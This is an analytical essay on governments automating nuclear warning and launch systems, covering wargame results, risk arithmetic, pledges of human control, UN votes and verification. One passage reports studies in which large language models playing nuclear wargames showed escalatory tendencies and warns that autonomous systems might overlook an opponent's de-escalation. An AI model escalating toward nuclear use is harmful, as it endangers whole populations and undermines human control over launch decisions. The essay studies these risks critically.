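Group discussion may also have made the players more cautious than some rulers would be. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons, which is unlikely to happen to Kim Jong Un. However, people seem to take the game more seriously than a survey. When the organisers gave the same scenario to online players and survey respondents, 97.5 per cent of the players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73 per cent of the survey respondents.

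### What would count against the argument

The most direct test would be to run the wargame again with automation and predelegation on the list of actions, and to report how many teams in each condition chose them. If vulnerable teams automated no more often than the others, the result would cast serious doubt on the argument. The organisers would need about 120 teams with a vulnerability and 120 without, roughly twice as many as in the original game, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 15 to 30 per cent in the share of teams that automate. They should also let some teams buy submarines or backup communications instead, since the argument assumes that better remedies are not available.

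The clearest counterexample among real states would be a government that was confident in its second strike but still let a machine launch nuclear weapons. An American or British system like this would qualify, unless documents showed that leaders had lost confidence first. The documents would have to address the leaders' fears directly, because if analysts infer insecurity from automation itself, no case could ever count against the argument. A system built for coercion, as in Schwartz and Horowitz's Estonian scenario, would also need separate treatment.

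China could provide a better test over the next decade. Schwartz and Horowitz expect it to have around 1,500 warheads by 2035, up from roughly 600 now. If these include many weapons that can survive a first strike, Chinese leaders should fear being disarmed less, while the country remains an autocracy. The insecurity argument then predicts less interest in risky automation. If China instead removed human checks from its warning or launch system while its leaders privately grew more confident that their arsenal would survive, distrust of soldiers or enthusiasm for AI would seem the better explanation.

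Insecure states that keep refusing to automate would also count against the argument, though less decisively, because they may have other reasons. India and Pakistan, for example, may lack the technology or prefer other remedies, or they may have automated in secret. A refusal would be stronger evidence if records showed that engineers had offered leaders a machine they believed would work, that the leaders expected to lose their ability to retaliate without it, and that they had no other remedy. If Surikov's account is true, the Soviet rejection of a fully automatic trigger for Perimeter comes close to such a case. But the Soviet Union already had command rockets that officers could launch, so its leaders may have rejected the trigger because they had a safer way to send the launch order.

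## How rivals respond to each other's automation, and what could restrain them

When a government automates part of its nuclear forces, it changes what its rival has to fear, and the rival may automate in response. In Schelling's account of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, each side also fears that the other might attack out of fear. Machines that act faster than people, or on weaker evidence, can give both sides more reason for this fear.

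### When fear feeds on itself

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two states would have a 1 per cent chance of attacking by mistake during a crisis if it ignored the other's nerves. Neither ignores them. Each sets its warning system to react to weaker evidence when the other looks dangerous, which adds a fraction *s* of the other's chance to its own. If *x* is the resulting chance for each state, then

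*x* = 1% + *sx*, so *x* = 1% / (1 − *s*).

When *s* is 0.5, each state's chance doubles to 2 per cent and stays there. When *s* is 0.8, it settles at 5 per cent, and as *s* approaches 1, the fear no longer settles.

If *s* is 0.8 and one state's automation adds one percentage point to its own chance of a mistaken attack, its total chance rises from 5 to 7.8 per cent. Its rival's total chance rises from 5 to 7.2 per cent, even though the rival has bought nothing and has not changed its doctrine.

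How strongly a rival reacts should depend on what the state has automated. A system like Perimeter acts only after nuclear explosions, so a rival with no plan to attack has only a malfunction to fear. Launch on warning is more frightening because it acts on alarms that the rival can neither see nor correct. Software that tracks mobile missiles directly threatens the rival's second strike. Schelling's caveat was that a quick-reacting opponent is harder to surprise, which lowers *s* and could even make it negative.

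### A 30-day crisis

The danger grows quickly when governments remove the people who check alarms. Suppose that two states are in a 30-day crisis, and each has a 1 per cent chance per day of a false alarm serious enough to prompt a launch. People catch 95 per cent of these alarms. Each state then has a 0.05 per cent chance per day of launching by mistake. Over the whole crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is

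1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)⁶⁰ ≈ 3%.

The exponent is 60 because two states each face 30 days of risk. If one state removes its people, every false alarm on its side becomes a launch, and the chance rises to 27 per cent, or to 45 per cent if both states do so.

Real alarms this serious are probably much rarer. If they occur on one day in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the three figures are about 0.03, 0.3 and 0.6 per cent. The ratios between the figures are more informative than their levels. Removing people on one side multiplies the danger roughly tenfold at either alarm rate.

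However careful its own officers are, the state that has not automated still faces a 26 per cent risk that its rival will launch by mistake. Automating in reply would not reduce that risk, because deterrence works only on governments that choose to attack, and it would add a similar risk that the state itself launches by mistake. A state with vulnerable silos might still automate, because launching on warning could save its missiles, though not its cities.

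The rival's automation also makes it harder for the careful state to dismiss its own alarms. Suppose the careful state's sensors detect 99 per cent of real attacks, and the only attack it fears is a mistaken launch by its rival. While the rival has people checking its alarms, the daily chance of such a launch is 0.05 per cent, and one of the careful state's alarms is about 5 per cent likely to be real. Once the rival removes those people, the daily chance rises to 1 per cent, and an alarm is as likely to be real as false. That 50 per cent chance is the threshold at which the insecure state in the launch-on-warning example would fire.

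Officers who know this will probably reject fewer alarms, so the 95 per cent figure is unlikely to hold. If it fell to 50 per cent in the state that still relied on officers, the chance of a mistaken launch by either side would rise from 27 to 36 per cent. One state's decision to automate can therefore weaken human control in the other, even if nobody there chooses to give it up.

### When alarms are connected

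These figures assume that alarms are independent, but a single rocket test could set off alarms on both sides, faults may cluster in the worst crises, and one side's reaction to an alarm could set off the other side's alarm. The table shows how each of these possibilities changes the result.

| How alarms occur | People on both sides | One side removes them | Both sides remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
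| Independently | 3% | 27% | 45% |
| Always on both sides at once | 3% | 26% | 26% |
| Only in one crisis in ten, at 10% a day | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| An alarm on one side has a 20% chance of causing one on the other | 4% | 31% | 45% |

If both sides have automated and the same events alarm both, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is lower than if their alarms came separately, because fewer days contain an alarm. But each of those days would bring two launches instead of one. If the alarms cluster in one crisis out of ten, the average chance of a launch also falls, to 10 per cent, but a launch in that crisis is almost certain if both sides have removed people from the launch decision.

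Only the last row shows a higher risk than if the two states' risks were independent. The state that kept its people catches most of its own false alarms, but it may put forces on alert first, and the rival's machine may respond to the alert by launching. When both sides have removed their people, the figure stays at 45 per cent because the first alarm has already caused a launch.

People's mistakes can be connected too. Officers who catch 95 per cent of false alarms on average might catch nearly all of them in most crises but almost none when their leaders have told them to expect an attack. The reassuring average would hide how little protection they gave in the crisis most like Able Archer.

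### What simulations add

This arithmetic assumes how people and machines will behave, while wargames let researchers observe it. RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* used a wargame about a conventional conflict between forces that relied heavily on autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve, which is risky when an opponent cannot see the setting. The game was exploratory and concerned conventional forces, so it shows one way escalation could happen but does not establish how often it would, or whether leaders would treat nuclear forces the same way.

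More recent studies have used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in place of leaders. In *Play to prevent*, a European Leadership Network commentary, Rautenbach (2025) reports that researchers found "significant escalatory tendencies" when such models played nuclear wargames. Other researchers warn that autonomous systems might take a tactical opportunity and miss an opponent's attempt to calm the crisis.

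Results like these are a reason to keep language models away from launch decisions, but they are weak evidence about what a government using one would do. In a game, the model follows instructions and chooses among options that researchers wrote, and different wording may produce different choices. The game also puts no real cities at risk. A successor released within months may behave differently, so a finding about one model can go out of date before a military has finished testing it.

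Rautenbach expects people in the large nuclear states to make the final decision in most cases, and worries more about software that advises them. Leaders might come to trust a model that was usually sensible, and its advice could then do great harm when it was wrong. A model that always recommended escalation would do little harm if leaders ignored it. Researchers have to study people and software together to learn whether leaders would trust a model or ignore it.

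Rautenbach proposes *experimental wargames* for this purpose. Organisers simplify the rules, change one thing at a time, such as whether players have an AI adviser, and run the game dozens or hundreds of times. Traditional games usually run only once, with many things changing together, so researchers cannot tell whether a particular piece of software made the difference. Such games can still influence policy. The American game Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange in 1983 and, according to Rautenbach, helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

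An experiment on reciprocal fear would need two live teams. In the cyber-nuclear wargame and the CSIS games, the opponent was part of the scenario, so researchers could not see how a rival would respond to a team's automation. Researchers could instead tell one team that the other had removed people from its warning system, then measure whether the first team raised its alert level, automated in turn or tried to negotiate. Comparing those results with games in which both teams kept people in their warning systems would give a rough estimate of *s*, which nobody knows.

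### Promises of human control

Nuclear-armed states have mostly tried to restrain automation by promising to keep people in charge. In July 2022, Britain, France and the United States set out principles for responsible nuclear-weapon states in a working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The French and British commitment covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call the Chinese commitment "a valuable first step" but describe the overall progress as modest.

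The 2022 French and British promise is broader than the Biden–Xi one, which would still allow software to process warnings and suggest responses. The 2022 promise also covers actions that *inform* the decision, so it could apply to software that merges sensor readings into a single score. How far it applies depends on what counts as involvement, because an officer who sees only that score is involved in some sense but has little control.

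A pledge to leave launch decisions to humans might also fail to rule out automatic retaliation. A leader who switches on such a system before a war could claim to have made the decision, since the machine only carries it out under conditions the leader accepted. To close this gap, the pledge would have to say *when* a person must decide, for instance after the warning and with the power to refuse.

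Requiring human approval can also provide little control. Rautenbach cites reports that Israeli officers using Lavender, an AI system that generated lists of targets in Gaza, sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds checking a name. The reports come from six unnamed officers and remain largely unverified. If they are right, officers approved some targets with little chance of catching a mistake. The Nuclear Threat Initiative raises the same problem for nuclear forces, where it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI assessments or have so little time that they must rely on the machine to keep up.

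American practice shows why the boundary matters. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting vast streams of data. That is compatible with the Biden–Xi wording, but whether it fits a promise covering everything critical to informing a decision depends on which data streams the commander meant.

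The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a wider but looser commitment. The United States launched it in 2023 to encourage shared norms for military AI in general, and sixty countries have endorsed it.

### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly addressed the risks of AI in nuclear command in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes this as the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks. The resolution demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

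The resolution, which is not legally binding, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

The three secure states voted against the resolution, while three states with more reason to feel insecure abstained. If insecurity explained these votes, the secure states should have been the most willing to agree. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, reports that the reasons they gave had little to do with wanting to automate a launch. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar.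 Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves first.

Pakistan's reasons fit the insecurity argument a little better. Its government complained that the resolution left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how states manage those systems and what they disclose about them. A weaker state has more to lose by describing its command arrangements, because an enemy could use the description to plan an attack. But a secure state may also dislike disclosure, and diplomats do not always give their real reasons.

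A vote against the resolution is therefore poor evidence that a government opposes human control. Britain and France had already promised human control in terms at least as strong as the resolution's. India also seems to accept the principle but reject the way the resolution states it. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that the resolution and India's 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, both express the conviction that human judgment must stay at the core of nuclear decisions.

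Talks on military AI continued in 2026 while older nuclear agreements weakened. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the NPT review conference ended without an agreed outcome, a few months after New START expired. In June, UN members and outside groups met in Geneva for an "informal exchange" on military AI rather than a negotiation. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices.

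On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those countries boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story on the website of the American radio station 95.5 WSB. The call therefore came only from states without nuclear weapons, which have no launch systems to restrain.

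### Why the least secure states hold out

The states least likely to automate give up the least by pledging not to. In the earlier example, a secure state gives up nothing by making this pledge, while an insecure one gives up a net gain of 0.004. If both decide by this arithmetic, the pledge will attract the secure state, which would not have automated anyway.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes the same point without numbers. Horowitz suggests that states less sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack may be unwilling to negotiate or sign an agreement on human control, particularly if they fear "decapitation at machine speed". North Korea would also have to explain how such an agreement fits its law on automatic strikes, although a standing order carried out by officers might satisfy the agreement.

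A rival could offer concessions in return for the insecure state's signature, but a simple exchange may fail. The rival gains by avoiding the 0.001 chance of accidental war that the machine would add. If it dreads that war as much as the insecure state does, it should offer concessions worth no more than 0.001 to itself, while the insecure state wants something worth at least 0.004. They can therefore agree only on a concession worth far more to the insecure state than to the rival. A believable promise not to attack the insecure state's command system could qualify, if the rival had never intended to attack it.

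A weak state may also refuse to sign the pledge because it wants its enemy to suspect that it has an automatic trigger, and signing would weaken that suspicion. It could refuse for this reason without ever building one.

### Checking software

Even a state that would like to sign an agreement limiting automation has to worry about whether others will comply. Inspectors can count missiles and submarines, but, as Horowitz notes, they cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. A console that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that goes ahead if the officer does nothing for 30 seconds. A programmer could switch between the two after the inspectors had left.

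Sharing the code would not prove that a state is complying, for the same reasons that an automated threat is hard to prove. Horowitz also warns that transparency might reveal a country's capabilities or help its opponents improve their own AI. A foreign expert who learned how the warning software rejects false alarms would also learn how to make a real attack look like one. The least secure state therefore has the strongest reason to keep inspectors out, even when it is complying.

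Even a small doubt about a state's pledge to keep people in its warning system greatly raises the risk a rival should assume. In the 30-day crisis, a state that keeps people in the system has a 1.5 per cent chance of launching by mistake, while one that has removed them has a 26 per cent chance. If a rival is 80 per cent sure that the pledge is genuine, it should put the risk at 6.4 per cent, more than four times the risk from a state it trusts completely. The rival would gain more from further evidence that people were checking the alarms than from another statement by the leader.

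Some of that evidence can come from people and hardware. A state could show foreign officers how it trains its watch crews, or let them observe an exercise in which a crew rejects a false alarm. It could also leave a physical gap between the warning computers and the launch transmitters, so that a person has to carry the order across. Inspectors could check such a gap more easily than they could check software. But an engineer could later bridge it, and the inspection would show a potential enemy where the equipment was.

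In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who directs the US disarmament group, proposes that nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks" in their command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A state could adopt these for its own safety. Using them to reassure a rival would be harder, because the rival would need to verify them, and a software firebreak is no easier to verify than the software it restrains.

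### Fail-safe reviews and incident agreements

A government can reduce the danger of its own automation without trusting its rivals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends *fail-safe reviews*, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier safety reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately.

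If reviews on both sides enabled people to catch 99 per cent of false alarms instead of 95 per cent, the chance of a mistaken launch in the 30-day crisis would fall from 3 to 0.6 per cent. An insecure state can accept such a review more easily than a pledge, because it keeps all its means of retaliation and need not show its findings to an enemy.

Making automation safer can also make it more attractive. The state with poor engineering in the earlier example would have gained 0.005 from automating, but refused because the machine would add 0.01 to the chance of accidental war. If a review fixed enough faults to cut that added risk to 0.001, the state would automate and take on a risk it would otherwise have avoided. A review can have the opposite effect on an overconfident government, which might shelve a machine it had believed almost risk-free after an honest inspection. Reviews are therefore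 most clearly useful for systems that a state already has or is certain to build.

Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed during the Cold War, the US and Soviet navies notified each other of certain movements and shared information so that neither misread what the other's ships were doing. Horowitz thinks the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly", and proposes a similar one for autonomous systems. Governments would tell each other about systems they had deployed, and explain accidents before a rival mistook them for attacks.

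Such an agreement could have helped with a lost nuclear-armed drone, or with a cyber tool that strayed into a command network. It would also apply to the last row in the table of connected alarms, where it would stop one side's alarm from causing the other's. With one side automated, that would cut the chance of a mistaken launch only from 31 to 27 per cent.

The explanation is harder to believe when it blames software. A captain whose ship has lost its steering can point to the broken rudder, but a government that says a program caused an attack may have no evidence it is willing to show. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. Its main value may be a record of honest notices that gives a rival some reason to believe one sent during a crisis.

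States could also share safety technology. Horowitz takes as his model the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. A modern equivalent would make AI systems safer without making them more capable, but he accepts that nobody has yet shown how it would work.

### Reducing the fear itself

None of these measures removes the state's reason for automating. Another approach is to reduce what the state would gain from automation. If an insecure state came to believe that its command system would survive an attack, it would have as little reason to automate as the state in the earlier example that built submarines and duplicated its communications. Nobody would then need to inspect its software, because it would no longer want to automate.

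| Measure | How it helps | Whether a rival can check it | Appeal to an insecure state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge of human control | Rules out machines that launch by themselves | Hardly at all | Low, because it gives up a possible remedy |
| Fail-safe review | Makes a state's own systems less likely to fail | Hardly, but it works without checking | High |
| Incident agreement | Helps explain accidents before a rival responds | Partly, by comparing notices with events | Moderate |
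| Limits on threats to command systems | Weaken the reason to automate | Missiles and interceptors partly; cyber tools hardly | High, if it believes them |

The most direct step would be an agreement not to attack nuclear command systems with missiles or through computer networks. It would address the weakness that led vulnerable teams in the cyber-nuclear wargame to plan for automation. States could support the agreement by keeping missile submarines away from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more warning time, and by separating nuclear command from conventional networks, so that an enemy could attack those networks without hitting nuclear command.

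These limits also have verification problems. A defender may be unable to tell an intruder who only reads messages in a command network from one preparing to disable it, and intelligence agencies will not readily give up spying on these networks to rule out sabotage. Missile submarines stay hidden by design, so a promise about where they patrol is difficult to check without making them easier to attack. Separate networks for conventional and nuclear forces are easier to see, at least in part, but they help only if the enemy knows which network serves which forces. In October 2024, however, the commander of US nuclear forces presented integration as a benefit, saying that AI offered "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities".

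Kimball also wants states to move away from postures that call for prompt nuclear retaliation, and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Slower postures would give each side more time to discover that an alarm was false. But a state whose missiles cannot survive an attack will see delay as a threat to its deterrent, so it would need missiles that could survive, or a less threatening rival, before it accepted a slower posture. Pakistan would find a sole-purpose promise even harder to make, because its nuclear weapons exist mainly to deter a conventional attack.

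The stronger states would have to give up capabilities they value. The ability to disable an enemy's command system serves the United States' long-standing policy of damage limitation. Perry World House notes that Trump also announced a large expansion of American air and missile defences, called Golden Dome, in January 2025. Even if those defences work poorly, they could make a state with few missiles less confident that a weakened second strike would get through.

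Researchers at Perry World House nevertheless think agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than agreements on other nuclear matters or on AI in general, because concern about AI has already produced some cooperation outside traditional arms control. They are looking for measures that Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept. The Biden–Xi understanding supports their optimism, since it required neither country to give up a weapon. Limits on threats to command systems would require greater concessions, and some of the insecure states that most need those limits, such as North Korea, have little to offer in exchange except a promise not to automate.
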